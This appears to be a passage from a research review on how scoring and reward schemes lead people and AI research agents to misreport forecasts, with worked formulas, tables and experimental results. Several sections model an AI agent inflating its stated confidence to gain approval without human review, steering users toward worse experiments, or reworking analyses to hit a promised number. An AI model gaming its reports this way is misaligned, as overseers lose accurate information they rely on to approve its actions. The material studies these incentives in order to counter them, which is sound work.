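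Timing has the same effect on an agent that prefers early payment. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, use a best-of-three match in which Alice has won the first game. She can win the match after the second game, but she can lose it only after the third. A forecaster who is paid as soon as the result is known, and who values early payment more, will overstate her chances. If e is the probability of an early success and early payment is worth 1 + r times as much as late payment, the best report under the quadratic score is

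q = (p + er)/(1 + er)

Suppose an experiment has a 0.7 chance of success, including a 0.4 chance that it passes its threshold at an interim check. If early payment is worth 1.5 times as much as later payment (r = 0.5), the agent reports 0.75 instead of 0.7. The agent would report too low a probability if the experiment could fail early, for instance because the code crashes in the first hour, but could succeed only at the end.

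A user in the top 1 percent on the forecasting site CSET-Foretell has described this motive openly. Sempere and Lawsen quote the user's comment under a question about whether the US government would file an antitrust suit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook. The user would gain many points if the question resolved yes, but it could probably resolve no only in five years, and by then, the user wrote, "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions".

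The same authors found a scoring rule that causes the distortion even when the forecaster is patient. The site Good Judgment Open averaged a forecaster's score over the time a question was open, then weighted it by the share of that time in which the forecaster had taken part. Suppose a question stays open for a year unless the event happens, and the event has a 10 percent chance of happening in the first two weeks and can't happen after that. Forecasts from those two weeks make up the whole score if the event happens, but count for only 2 weeks in 52 if it doesn't. They therefore carry 26 times as much weight when the event happens, and a forecaster who believes 10 percent does best to report 74 percent.

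Hoga and Lehmann looked for the timing effect in data from Metaculus, a site where users earn reputation points for accuracy. They compared 775 questions with a scheduled answer, such as an election result, with 798 questions that could resolve early only if the answer was yes. Their main analysis compared how each of 202 active forecasters did on the two kinds of question, and reweighted the forecasts so that both kinds covered similar topics. Forecasts were well calibrated on the scheduled questions but too high on the others. In the fitted model for those other questions, events that happened 70 percent of the time had an average forecast of about 79 percent.

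The pattern fits the theory, but discounting is probably not the whole cause. By the weighting formula, a forecaster would move from 0.70 to 0.79 only if points after a yes were worth about 60 percent more than points after a no. Discounting alone is unlikely to create so large a difference, because half of the forecasts looked less than four months ahead. Hoga and Lehmann note that forecasts were too low on a limited set of questions that could resolve early only with a no, and they argue that a cognitive bias would not reverse in this way. But a forecaster who sincerely overestimates how soon things change would show both patterns. The data show that miscalibration depends on how questions resolve, but not how much of it is deliberate.

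### A bonus for surprising successes

An unexpected success usually teaches more than an expected one, so a designer may want to pay more for it. The simplest way is to add a bonus of λ(1 − q) after a success, using the agent's own report as the measure of surprise. The average payment, leaving out terms that don't depend on the report, is

−(q − p)² + pλ(1 − q)

Its slope is zero at

q = p(1 − λ/2)

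With λ = 0.5, an agent with a belief of 0.7 reports 0.525. This lowers its average forecast score by 0.031 and raises its average bonus by 0.061. At λ = 2 or above, it reports zero whatever it believes.

The bonus also distorts the record it was meant to improve. A reader will see a success that was forecast at 50%, although the agent thought it more likely than not. If the designer knows that the agent is risk-neutral and λ is below 2, the designer can recover the agent's belief by dividing the report by 1 − λ/2. A risk-averse agent would lower its report further, so this correction would be too small.

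### Reports that decide funding

The schemes so far assume that the experiment runs whatever the agent says, but funders often ask for a forecast to decide whether to fund the experiment. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a mayor who will move a ceremony from the park to a banquet hall if rain is likely enough, and who asks a forecaster related to the hall's owner. The forecaster gains from the decision as well as from the score. Boutilier proposes compensating the forecaster for that interest, which requires knowing its size.

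The simplest case is a benefit that rises in a straight line with the report. Suppose the chance of funding is equal to q and funding is worth γ to the agent. The agent maximizes γq − (q − p)², and its best report is

q = p + γ/2

With γ = 0.2, an agent with a belief of 0.7 reports 0.8. Every agent inflates by the same 0.1, except that agents with beliefs above 0.9 all report 1. A reader who knows γ can recover the belief behind any report below 1 by subtracting 0.1. A reader who doesn't know γ will need many results to notice the inflation, and the number needed is proportional to the inverse square of the inflation.

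However, this scheme is a poor way to choose projects, because a project with a 20 percent chance of success has a 30 percent chance of being funded.

### Why the best funding rule makes reports dishonest

Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, ask which funding rule serves the principal best (the principal is whoever makes the decision) when the agent knows the rule and responds to it. Their main application is an AI agent that states its confidence and seeks permission to act without human review. Let A(q) be the probability of approval after a report q. Approval is worth γ to the agent, and β is the weight on its forecast score. Under the quadratic score, the agent chooses q to maximize

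γA(q) − β(q − p)²

The second term is the average score the agent loses by misreporting. The agent bears this loss whether or not it gets approval. For other strictly proper scores, a different measure of the loss replaces this term.

Suppose the principal gains 3 units if a project succeeds, loses 2 if it fails, and neither gains nor loses if it is declined. The principal breaks even when it believes the project has a 0.4 probability of success, because 0.4 × 3 = 0.6 × 2. It wants to approve exactly those projects it believes have a higher probability than that.

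A straight-line rule cannot do this. An agent with a belief of 0.3 can always report 0.3, so any chance of approval at that report lets some bad projects through. The same is true of every report below 0.4, so the rule must be zero across that range. But a straight line that is zero over a range is zero everywhere, so it approves nobody. The best rule therefore has to stay at zero below 0.4 and then rise.

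Wherever approval rises with the report, the agent has a reason to overstate its forecast. Raising the report slightly increases approval in proportion to the change, but lowers the expected score only by the square of the change. Where approval jumps at a threshold, an agent whose honest forecast is just below it can report just above it and lose almost no expected score. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that the only approval rules of this kind that keep every agent honest are those that ignore the report, so a principal that uses the forecast to decide gives the agent a reason to distort it.

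### The reserve report

The principal can still choose the right projects if it allows for misreporting. Suppose approval is worth 0.09 units of forecast score, so that γ/β = 0.09. An agent will misstate its belief by up to 0.3 to get approval, because a misstatement of 0.3 lowers its expected score by 0.3² = 0.09. If the principal ignores this and approves every report of at least 0.4, every agent with a belief above 0.1 will report at least 0.4 and be approved.

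The solution is to set the bar at the report where the break-even agent is indifferent between lying and being declined. Lovén and Tarkoma call this the reserve. Under the quadratic score it is

reserve = break-even belief + √(γ/β) = 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7

| Agent's belief | Score lost by reporting 0.7 | Best report | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.30 | Declined |
| 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.70 | Approved |
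| 0.65 | 0.0025 | 0.70 | Approved |
| 0.85 | No need to misreport | 0.85 | Approved |

Agents with beliefs below 0.4 report honestly because they would lose more than they would gain by reporting 0.7. Those with beliefs between 0.4 and 0.7 all report 0.7, and those with beliefs above 0.7 report honestly. The principal approves the same projects it would approve if it knew the agents' beliefs.

The principal does not need to know how many good and bad projects there are, because the reserve depends only on the break-even belief, the value of approval and the score. For example, with a break-even belief of 0.6 and γ/β = 0.04, the reserve is 0.80 under the quadratic score but 0.73 under the logarithmic score, another common proper rule.

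The cut-off does not have to be sudden either. In the example, a chance of approval that rises linearly from 0 at a report of 0.55 to 1 at a report of 0.7 sorts the projects equally well. A gentler slope causes some mistakes near the break-even point, but they do little harm if the slope is only slightly too gentle.

The forecasts remain wrong, which matters to anyone who uses them for something other than approving projects. If beliefs above 0.4 are spread evenly up to 1, the approved projects succeed 70 percent of the time on average, but their average report is 0.775. No correction can recover the individual beliefs between 0.4 and 0.7, since they all produce the same report. Lovén and Tarkoma therefore separate uses in which the report only has to exceed a threshold from uses in which somebody acts on the probability itself, such as a clinician reading a risk score. They show that in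 the first kind of use, charging the agent for approval would restore honest reports without improving the choice of projects.

### When the reserve fails

The result holds only if approval is worth little enough to the agent. In the example, the break-even agent can lose at most 0.36 by lying, which happens when it reports 1. If γ/β exceeds 0.36, it will report whatever gets its project approved, so no fixed threshold correctly separates good projects from bad ones. The principal can instead reject every report below 1 and approve reports of 1 only some of the time. With γ/β = 0.72, approving half of the reports of 1 keeps out every project below 0.4 but also rejects half of the good ones.

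The principal must also commit to its rule in advance and know γ/β. For an AI agent, that ratio comes from training and may be unknown to whoever approves its requests. If the true ratio were 0.16 instead of 0.09, agents would inflate their reports by 0.4, and those with beliefs as low as 0.3 would clear a bar of 0.7. The model also covers only a single decision with a yes-or-no outcome, and it leaves out what an agent might lose later if caught exaggerating.

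Lovén and Tarkoma assume that every agent values approval equally. A research agent that earns B only if its experiment is funded and then succeeds values funding at pB, so agents with better projects value it more. A reserve can still work, because agents with weaker projects have less to gain from lying as well as more to lose. With β = 1, the break-even agent gains 0.4B from funding, so the bar should be 0.4 + √(0.4B). Reports cannot exceed 1, so this is possible only if B is at most 0.9. At the running example's B = 1, even a bar of 1 results in funding for agents with beliefs of about 0.38 or higher. The resulting error in project choice is small, but every funded agent has reported that success is certain.

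The condition hardest to meet in research is that the forecast gets scored even if the principal declines the project. This is reasonable when a human then takes over the task or someone runs a cheap version of the experiment anyway. It fails when a declined experiment never runs. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) notes that an ordinary proper score does not produce honest reports when only the chosen action's outcome is observed. Boutilier's model avoids this problem because the mayor learns whether it rained no matter where the ceremony is held.

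Suppose the principal funds any experiment with a report of at least 0.5, and an unfunded agent receives nothing. An agent that is sure its experiment will fail can report 0.5, get funded and collect a forecast score of 0.75. If the bar rises to 0.9, this agent still earns 0.19 for a forecast it knows to be badly wrong, so no bar below 1 deters any agent from seeking funding. This happens because of the constant 1 in the quadratic score, which has no effect on reports when every forecast is scored but here becomes a payment for being funded.

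### Directions of error

The table gives the best report of a risk-neutral agent with a belief of 0.7. The funding rows assume that every forecast gets scored.

| Scheme | Best report | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast score plus success reward | 0.70 | None |
| Pass mark of 0.9 on the total, B = 1 | Anything up to 0.316 | Down; up if the bar is high enough |
| Success multiplied by accuracy | 1 | Up |
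| Failures scored half as often | 0.82 | Up; down if successes are scored less often |
| Success paid sooner (e = 0.4, r = 0.5) | 0.75 | Up; down if failures are paid sooner |
| Surprise bonus, λ = 0.5 | 0.525 | Down |
| Funding benefit of 0.2q | 0.80 | Up |
| Funding bar at the reserve of 0.7 | 0.70 | None here; up for beliefs between 0.4 and 0.7 |
| Prize for the best forecaster, one rival at 0.8 | Anything above 0.8 | Depends on the rivals |

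A real scheme may combine several of these rewards, and their opposite effects on the report can cancel. A success reward lowers a risk-averse agent's report, while funding that depends on the report raises any agent's report. The agent with exponential utility and a = 1 reports 0.47 when B = 1 and its belief is 0.7. Adding a funding benefit of 0.67q brings its best report back to 0.70. An auditor who checked only experiments that the agent believed had a 0.7 chance of success would find its forecasts calibrated if its beliefs were. But under the same payments, the agent reports 0.48 for an experiment that it believes has a 0.3 chance. And if the laboratory stopped using forecasts to allocate funds, perhaps to make them more honest, the report at 0.7 would fall back to 0.47.

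## Theory: reward designs that keep honest reporting optimal

Adding a fixed success reward to a proper forecast score keeps a risk-neutral agent honest, but not a risk-averse one. In the running example, an agent with a belief of 0.7, a success reward of B = 1 and exponential utility with a = 1 reports 0.47 instead of 0.7. A designer who wants an honest forecast can change the form of the payments or ask someone else for the forecast.

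### Smaller forecast payments

Paying very little for the forecast brings the agent's report close to its belief only when the agent has no stake in the result. Without a success reward, the agent reports 0.64 under the full quadratic score and 0.69 under one tenth of it. With a success reward of B = 1, shrinking the score moves the report from 0.47 to 0.46, because the agent still has a stake in the result.

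Armantier and Treich also object that experimenters pay for forecasts to get careful answers, and tiny payments give little reason to be careful. If the payment is one tenth of the quadratic score, misstating a forecast by 0.1 lowers the average payment by 0.001.

### Paying for one of the two at random

The designer can instead toss a coin after the experiment and pay either the forecast score or the success reward, but never both. The agent's expected utility is then

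½[p u(S₁(q)) + (1 − p) u(S₀(q))] + ½[p u(B) + (1 − p) u(0)]

The second bracket does not contain the report q, so the agent reports as if there were no success reward. In the example, it reports 0.64. The coin does not have to be fair, as long as the forecast has some chance of counting.

The remaining error comes from the risk in the forecast score. Here a smaller score does help, because the coin has removed the agent's stake in the outcome. If the score is cut to a tenth of its size, the agent reports 0.69. The designer can double the success reward to make up for paying it only half the time, since its size no longer affects the report. Doubling the forecast score as well would increase the error, lowering the report to about 0.61.

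The coin covers only payments the designer controls. If the agent also gains something outside the scheme when the experiment works, it keeps that gain even when the coin selects the forecast, so it still hedges. The argument also assumes that the agent evaluates the two sides of the coin separately, as expected utility theory prescribes. Experiments can test whether people do this.

Armantier and Treich describe a related method from game experiments, in which a participant plays against one partner but forecasts the move of another. A laboratory could similarly pay the success reward on one run of an experiment and score the forecast on a second run. If the runs differ only by independent chance, such as the random numbers used in training, the exponential agent reports 0.64. But if the main doubt is whether the idea works at all, the two runs will usually succeed or fail together. The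 agent then has nearly the same stake as before, and its report falls towards 0.47.

### Paying in lottery tickets

In theory, a designer can entirely remove the effect of risk aversion by paying the agent in chances to win a single prize. Suppose the prize is worth 2. The designer adds the forecast score to the success reward, which gives a total between 0 and 2, and sets the agent's probability of winning to half that total.

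| Report | Chance of the prize after success | Chance after failure | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (honest) | 95.5% | 25.5% | 74.5% |
| 0.47 | 86.0% | 39.0% | 71.9% |

The agent receives either the prize or nothing, so its expected utility depends only on its overall chance of winning, which honest reporting maximizes. Shading the report would still move tickets from success to failure, but this no longer works as insurance, because each additional percentage point in the chance of winning is worth the same to the agent. The designer does not need to know the agent's utility function, only that the agent prefers the prize to nothing.

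Armantier and Treich stress that all payments, including the stake, must be in tickets. If the designer pays the success reward in money, the agent reports 0.46, as it does under the lottery method that Kadane and Winkler studied. A stake outside the scheme also distorts the report. Even when all payments are in tickets, the method fails for an agent that does not take probabilities at face value, such as one that gives too little weight to an increase from 86 to 95.5 percent.

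### Correcting the payment for known utility

A designer who knows the agent's utility function u can keep fixed payments and correct for risk aversion directly. Let h(q, x) be a proper score measured in units of utility, and let c be the extra utility the agent should get from a success. The total payment is

T(q, x) = u⁻¹(h(q, x) + cx)

The inverse function u⁻¹ converts an amount of utility into the payment that provides it. The agent's expected utility is therefore the expected value of h, plus cp. Since cp does not depend on the report, honesty remains optimal. The agent still gains from a better chance of success because cp rises with p.

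*Proper scoring rules with arbitrary value functions* (Fang, Stinchcombe and Whinston, 2010) states the underlying result that if paying h keeps a risk-neutral expert honest, paying u⁻¹(h) does the same for an expert with utility u. Adding a reward c to the score after a success leaves the score proper, but c has to be added before the conversion, so that a success pays u⁻¹(h + c). Paying u⁻¹(h) and then adding B in money would create a stake again.

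For the exponential agent, it is convenient to write utility as 1 − e^(−z), which describes the same preferences and gives zero utility to a payment of zero. No payment can provide a utility of 1 or more, so h + cx must stay below 1. Giving both the quadratic score S and the success a weight of 0.432 keeps the payment between 0 and 2:

T = −ln[1 − 0.432(S + x)]

| Report | Payment after success | Payment after failure | Average payment | Equally good certain payment |
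|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (honest) | 1.75 | 0.25 | 1.30 | 1.03 |
| 0.47 | 1.36 | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.97 |

Under the original scheme, lowering its forecast from 0.70 to 0.47 reduced the agent's reward by 0.19 after a success and raised it by 0.27 after a failure. Under the corrected scheme, the same change reduces the reward by 0.39 after a success and raises it by only 0.16 after a failure. The agent would still like to insure against failure, but it would now have to give up too much reward after a success to do so.

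Each of these payments is the certain amount that the agent values as much as its lottery tickets for a prize of 2. Liu and Saona interpret one of their own scoring rules the same way. The tickets cost the designer 1.49 on average and the certain payments cost 1.30, because a risk-averse agent accepts less money if it bears less risk. The saving depends on the designer knowing the agent's utility function.

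Liu and Saona also prove that no other kind of fixed payment works for an agent with exponential utility. Their proof replaces each payment s with e^(−as), whose average the agent wants to minimize. A scheme keeps the agent honest exactly when these transformed payments lie on the tangent lines of a positive concave function G(p), or on lines that touch it from above where it has a corner. In the example, G(p) = 1 − 0.432(1 + p²), but the designer can choose a different positive concave function.

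### When the utility function is wrong or unknown

Correcting for the wrong degree of risk aversion also distorts reports. The payments in the table are designed for a = 1. Under them, a risk-neutral agent with a belief of 0.7 reports 0.94, because high reports earn a large payment after a success and the agent does not mind the risk. An agent with the same belief and a = 2 reports 0.47. The designer therefore needs a good estimate of a, and the agent's attitude to risk must not change between the estimate and the forecast.

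In *Dual Scoring*, Chambers, Healy and Lambert construct a rule for a designer who knows only an upper limit on the agent's risk aversion. The rule puts a uniform bound on misreports, but it does not make every report exactly honest.

A reward design can also fail because the agent does not maximize expected utility. In some theories of human choice, people weight outcomes by distorted versions of their probabilities. Carvalho (2015), in *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*, finds that scores tailored to such people reveal the distorted weights, which may differ from their beliefs.

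One scheme that worked for every degree of risk aversion would be better, but Liu and Saona show that with fixed payments only two kinds are possible, apart from some extra freedom when the agent reports certainty. One kind ignores the report. The other pays a fixed high amount if the outcome the agent reported as more likely occurs, and a fixed low amount if it doesn't.

An extremely risk-averse agent cares only about its worst possible payment. If one report had a better worst payment than another, such an agent would choose it regardless of its beliefs. All reports short of certainty must therefore have the same worst payment, which allows at most two different pairs of payments. If a right answer paid more when the answer was "success", the belief at which the agent switched answers would depend on its risk aversion.

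Without random payments, the designer can pay a research agent extra for success only by ignoring its report, which reveals nothing about the agent's belief. A scheme that has the agent name the likelier outcome can't include that extra pay. Paying in lottery tickets avoids this tradeoff because the payment itself is random. Liu and Saona cite earlier work by Lambert showing that randomizing over fixed prizes can reveal exact probabilities even when the designer knows little about the agent's attitude to risk.

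### Subtracting the agent's interest

Since the stake causes the extra distortion, the designer could remove the stake. Boutilier develops this approach for experts who care about the decision their forecast influences. The principal pays the expert a proper score minus whatever the expert gains from the chosen decision. Boutilier proves that if such an expert maximizes its expected total gain, every payment rule that keeps it honest has this form.

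Applied to the success reward, the rule would pay B after a success and immediately deduct it. This would leave the agent with only the forecast score, which gives it no reason to prefer success as such. A risk-averse agent would still misreport its probability as 0.64. The mayor in Boutilier's example never wanted the forecaster to have a stake in the banquet hall, whereas the designer of a research agent introduced B on purpose to give the agent a stake in success. The utility-corrected payment keeps that incentive through the term cx.

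Compensation is more useful for offsetting stakes that the designer did not want, such as the agent's gain from getting its experiment funded. If funding is worth 0.2 to the agent, the designer can deduct 0.2 from its payment whenever the experiment goes ahead. The deduction does not have to be exact. Boutilier shows that if the designer knows each of the agent's gains to within a range of width δ, the agent can gain at most 2δ by misreporting. Under the quadratic score, a misreport lowers the agent's expected score by the square of its size, so with δ = 0.01 a risk-neutral agent's report can differ from its true belief by at most about 0.14.

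The deduction may also leave an expert worse off than if they had made no forecast. If participation is voluntary, the principal has to raise the score enough to prevent this, which becomes expensive when the expert's interest is large and opposed to the principal's. Boutilier therefore recommends asking experts whose interests are small or already aligned with the principal's.

### A forecaster without a stake

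A laboratory could pay one agent only for success in running the experiment and another only for accuracy in forecasting its result. The forecaster would have no success reward to hedge, so a small accuracy reward, or one paid in lottery tickets, would keep its report close to its belief.

An outsider lacks some of the research agent's knowledge. The agent may have seen a pilot run, or know that the code works only with one particular setting. Suppose a pilot leaves the agent with a belief of either 0.9 or 0.5, each half the time, while an outsider who has not seen the pilot always believes 0.7. With honest reports, the agent would earn an average forecast score of 0.83 and the outsider would earn 0.79. With B = 1 and a = 1, the agent lowers its two reports to 0.69 and 0.34, but its average forecast score is still about 0.795. In this example, the agent's dishonest reports are slightly more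 accurate than the outsider's honest ones, and they also distinguish the good pilots from the bad ones.

The outsider could do research first, but it needs an incentive. Armantier and Treich raise this as a general problem with forecasters who have no stake. Liu and Saona give an example of an assessment that moves a forecaster's belief from 0.5 to either 0.75 or 0.25. The assessment raises a risk-neutral forecaster's average quadratic score by only 0.0625, so the forecaster will pay at most that much for it. If the forecaster instead receives 1 for predicting the outcome correctly and 0 otherwise, the assessment is worth 0.25.

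That stronger incentive makes the forecast less precise, because a forecaster who believes 0.75 gets the same payments from reporting 0.6 or 0.9. Liu and Saona prove more generally that when payments must stay within fixed limits, a rule that gives the strongest possible incentive to get informed can treat all reports above the forecaster's initial belief alike, and likewise all those below it. The designer may then have to choose between giving the forecaster more reason to investigate and getting a report that reveals the forecaster's exact belief.

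The outsider could also ask the research agent what it knows, but Bacon and colleagues found that workers on software teams reliably share information only if their own pay rewards accuracy. Paying the research agent for accuracy as well as for positive results would again give it a reason to hedge.

### Bonuses for setting a target and meeting it

Soviet planners faced a version of the same problem. A factory manager who earned a bonus for beating a target had good reason to understate what the factory could produce. A reform that began in 1971 let managers choose their own targets and paid them more for choosing higher ones. The economist Weitzman analysed the scheme in *The new Soviet incentive model* in 1976.

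Let t be the chosen target and y the actual output. Apart from a constant, the bonus is

βt + α(y − t) if output reaches the target
βt − γ(t − y) if output falls short

The rates satisfy 0 < α < β < γ. A promised unit of output earns β, an unpromised extra unit earns only α, and each missing unit costs γ. If the manager knows exactly what the factory will produce, the best target is that amount.

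With uncertain output, suppose the manager raises the target by one small unit. This adds β to the bonus for certain. If output turns out to reach the target, the manager loses α, because one unit that would have counted as extra output is now part of the promise. If output falls short, the manager loses γ. Writing F for the probability of falling short, the gain and the expected loss balance when

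β = α(1 − F) + γF, which gives F = (β − α)/(γ − α)

The risk-neutral manager therefore chooses the honest target, which is the (β − α)/(γ − α) quantile of the manager's beliefs about output. Output has that probability of missing the target. Soviet guidelines set α at least 30 percent below β and γ at least 30 percent above it. If both gaps are exactly 30 percent, the probability is one half and the manager reports the median. Weitzman recommends setting β, α and γ in proportion to, respectively, the real value of a promised unit, the value of an unexpected one and the cost of a shortfall.

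The formula is less different from the earlier schemes than it looks. Rearranging it gives

βy − (β − α)(y − t) if output reaches the target
βy − (γ − β)(t − y) if output falls short

The bonus is a success reward of β per unit of output minus a penalty for missing the target in either direction. This penalty is a proper score for a quantile, so the Soviet scheme has the same structure as a forecast score plus a success reward, and the same weakness. Weitzman notes that a risk-averse manager chooses a more conservative target. For example, with rates of 0.7, 1 and 1.3, an agent with a = 1 that thinks its output is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 promises about 0.39, although its median is 0.5.

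A research agent could use such a scheme to promise the size of an improvement, such as the number of points by which a new method will beat the old one. For a yes-or-no result, the scheme reveals much less about the agent's belief. A risk-neutral agent promises complete success if its probability of success is above (γ − β)/(γ − α), and no success if it is below. With Soviet rates that target the median, an agent makes the same promise whether its probability is 0.51 or 0.99.

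The best target also depends on effort. A manager who can make up a missing unit at a personal cost below γ gains by doing so, and Weitzman shows that this cost then replaces γ in the formula. The manager therefore picks a more ambitious target and works to reach it, which makes a factory's plan more reliable. But a research agent might also close the gap by trying different analyses until one reached the promised number, so the scheme needs the same protection against altered experiments as any other success reward.

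The scheme's other weakness is what economists call the ratchet effect. If planners use this year's output to set next year's terms, a manager who does well this year will face harder terms later, and so has an incentive to hold back. Weitzman thought fixing the rates for five years would reduce this problem but not eliminate it. *The New Soviet Incentive Model* (Snowberger, 1977) extended the analysis to risk aversion and to two periods in which planners adjust targets after seeing performance. Grigoriadis says in undated lecture slides that letting managers propose higher targets did not work in practice because of the ratchet effect. A laboratory that raises its threshold for a positive result after every success would create the same incentive.

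The idea also reached private companies. *Tie Salesmen's Bonuses to Their Forecasts* (Jacob Gonik, 1978) described a plan at IBM in Brazil that based a salesperson's bonus on both actual sales and the salesperson's own forecast. As in the Soviet scheme, the bonus for any given level of sales was highest if the forecast had been exactly right, and selling more always paid more than selling less.

### When the agent also chooses the experiment

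So far the experiment has been fixed, but often the agent proposes several experiments with a forecast for each, and the user runs the one that looks best. The user then observes only that experiment's outcome, so the other forecasts are never scored.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) adapts an example in which an agent earns more by misreporting. One option has a 0.5 chance of a good outcome, the other has a 0.25 chance, and the user picks the option with the higher forecast. An agent paid only the quadratic score earns an average of 0.75 if it is honest. If it reports 0.2 for the better option, the user picks the worse one, and the agent earns an average of about 0.81 because that option's outcome is easier to predict.

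Their solution is to pay the agent the value of the result to the user, plus a small proper score for the forecast on the chosen experiment. They scale both parts to lie between 0 and 1 and multiply the score by a factor Δ. They prove that if the average values of any two experiments always differ by more than Δ, a risk-neutral agent steers the user to the best experiment and forecasts its result honestly. The score is too small to make a worse experiment attractive but still makes the honest forecast the best one.

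The size of the forecast score can change which experiment the agent recommends. Suppose a bold experiment has a 0.5 chance of a result worth 1, and a safe experiment is certain to give a result worth 0.45. With a full-sized quadratic score, the agent earns 1.25 on average from the bold experiment and 1.45 from the safe one, so it steers the user to the safe one. With the score scaled down to Δ = 0.04, it earns 0.53 on average from the bold experiment and 0.49 from the safe one, so it favors the bold one.

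The running example does not need this gap, because every success is worth the same amount B. If the quadratic score has weight k, an agent that chooses an experiment with success probability p and forecasts honestly earns Bp + k(1 − p + p²) on average. If k is at most B, this average rises with p from 0 to 1, so the agent always prefers the experiment most likely to succeed. Developers who train language models with a reward for correct answers and a Brier penalty use much the same sum.

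Neither version rewards honest forecasts for experiments the user rejects, so the agent can report zero for all of them without losing anything. Boeken and colleagues show that no score can make honesty strictly best for options the user is certain not to choose. A user who needs those forecasts can give every experiment some chance of running and divide each experiment's score by its chance of running. But if an experiment with a 5 percent chance does run, its score is multiplied by 20, which is a large gamble for a risk-averse agent.

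The theorem also assumes that the agent maximizes its average payment. The agent with a = 1 would still shade its forecast for the chosen experiment. Paying the whole sum in lottery tickets would fix this if the agent maximizes expected utility, because it would then maximize the average that the theorem uses.

### Testing the direction of a misreport

A stake that the designer does not know about can make any of these designs fail. Tsakas's test for the direction of a misreport can still detect the error with one additional choice.

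The agent first makes a forecast and receives its forecast payment in lottery tickets for a prize. The designer then needs some action that would raise the chance of success by an unknown amount. For an economist forecasting whether a journal will accept her paper, Tsakas suggests a promise that a prominent colleague will comment on the draft before she submits it. For a research agent, it could be extra computing time. The agent chooses between two coin tosses:

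- **Together:** the agent gets both the prize and the help, or neither.
- **Apart:** the agent gets the prize without the help, or the help without the prize.

Both tosses give the agent a 50 percent chance of the prize and a 50 percent chance of the help. They differ only in whether the prize comes with the help, which makes success more likely. An agent that values the prize more after a success prefers to get the two together. It also overstates its belief, because it wants its tickets to win after a success. An agent that values the prize more after a failure prefers to get them separately, and it understates its belief.

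In the running example, suppose the success reward of 1 is paid in money, the prize is also worth 1, and the help would raise the chance of success from 0.7 to 0.8. The prize adds 0.35 to the agent's expected utility without the help and 0.31 with it. The agent therefore chooses to have the prize and the help apart, which correctly shows that its report of 0.46 is too low. The designer could conclude this without knowing about the success reward.

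The test requires an exactly fair coin and an agent that cares about the help only because it makes success more likely. An agent that wanted computing time for its own sake would break the second condition if having that time also changed how much it valued the prize. The designer should pay for only one of the two tasks, chosen at random, and provide the help only if the coin toss is chosen. Otherwise the agent could anticipate the help when making its forecast.

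### The designs compared

The reports below are for an agent with a belief of 0.7, B = 1 and a = 1, unless the row says otherwise.

| Design | Report | Main assumptions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very small forecast score | 0.46 | No stake in the result | The success reward is a stake |
| One payment chosen at random | 0.64, or 0.69 with one tenth of the score | Expected utility; no outside stake | Leaves the risk in the forecast score |
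| Both payments in lottery tickets | 0.70 | Expected utility; no outside stake | Fails if the agent misweights probabilities |
| Payment corrected for utility | 0.70 | Known utility; no outside stake | Reports of 0.94 or 0.47 if a is really 0 or 2 |
| Success reward cancelled | 0.64 | Known stake | Removes the reason to succeed |
| Separate forecaster | Close to the forecaster's own belief if the score is small | Forecaster has no stake | Loses the agent's private knowledge |
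| Bonus for a target and its fulfilment | A target instead of a probability | Numerical result; risk neutrality; terms that stay fixed | Says little about yes-or-no results |
| Value of the result plus a small score | 0.70 if risk-neutral | Risk neutrality; clear gaps between experiments | No honest forecasts for rejected experiments |
| Tsakas's test | Direction of the error only | Help that matters only through the chance of success | Does not measure the size of the error |

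## Laboratory experiments: do people hedge when paid for both?

Experimenters cannot observe a forecaster's belief directly, but they can choose events whose probabilities anyone can work out. A participant who knows that an event has a 70 percent chance but reports 57 percent is misreporting. Economists have used such events, and some simple games, to test whether people hedge.

### Dice and bonuses in Ouagadougou

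Armantier and Treich ran their experiment in the capital of Burkina Faso in June 2009, with 301 current and former university students in seven treatments. For each of 30 events based on the roll of two ten-sided dice, with chances from 3 to 90 percent, participants picked one of 149 rows in a table. Each row listed one payment if the event occurred and another if it did not. The payments followed the quadratic score, with a maximum of 4,000 CFA francs (about $9). Picking a row therefore amounted to stating a probability, although the instructions never mentioned probabilities. At the end, the experimenter drew one of the 30 events, rolled the dice and paid everyone for that event.

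In two treatments, participants also received a bonus of 2,000 or 8,000 francs if the event occurred. As multiples of the top forecast payment, these success rewards are B = 0.5 and B = 2.

Armantier and Treich fitted a curve to the reports in each treatment. For an event with probability p, it gives

report = exp[−(−ln p)^s × (−ln c)^(1−s)]

Here c is the probability at which people report honestly on average, and s is the slope of the curve at that point. Honest reporting at every probability would give a slope of 1, and a slope near 0 would mean that people reported almost the same number for every event. The last column below applies the fitted curves to an event with a 70 percent probability.

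| Treatment | Predicted crossing | Fitted crossing (c) | Fitted slope (s) | Report for a 70 percent event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast score only | 0.5 | 0.480 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Bonus of 2,000 francs | 0.25 | 0.425 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Bonus of 8,000 francs | None (shading everywhere) | 0.393 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Optional bet, pays double | 0.5 | 0.493 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Optional bet, pays four times | 0.25 | 0.402 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
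| Forecast score times ten | 0.5 | 0.501 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| No payment for accuracy | No prediction | 0.499 | 0.90 | 0.68 |

The bonuses lowered reports of likely events, and the larger bonus lowered them more. The hedging formula predicts this direction, but the effect was smaller than predicted. An agent with exponential utility that reports 0.65 without a bonus has a risk aversion of about a = 0.77. The formula predicts that it will report 0.58 with the smaller bonus and 0.38 with the larger one. People's reports fell by more than half the predicted amount with the smaller bonus, but by less than a third of it with the larger one.

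For unlikely events, the bonuses did not lower reports. The same exponential agent would cut its report for a 15 percent event from about 0.22 to 0.07 with the larger bonus. The fitted curves give 0.23 without the bonus and 0.26 with it. One possible reason is that hedging against a likely failure earns very little. Cutting the report from 0.26 to 0.07 would have added only about 250 francs, or 55 cents, to the payment after a failure.

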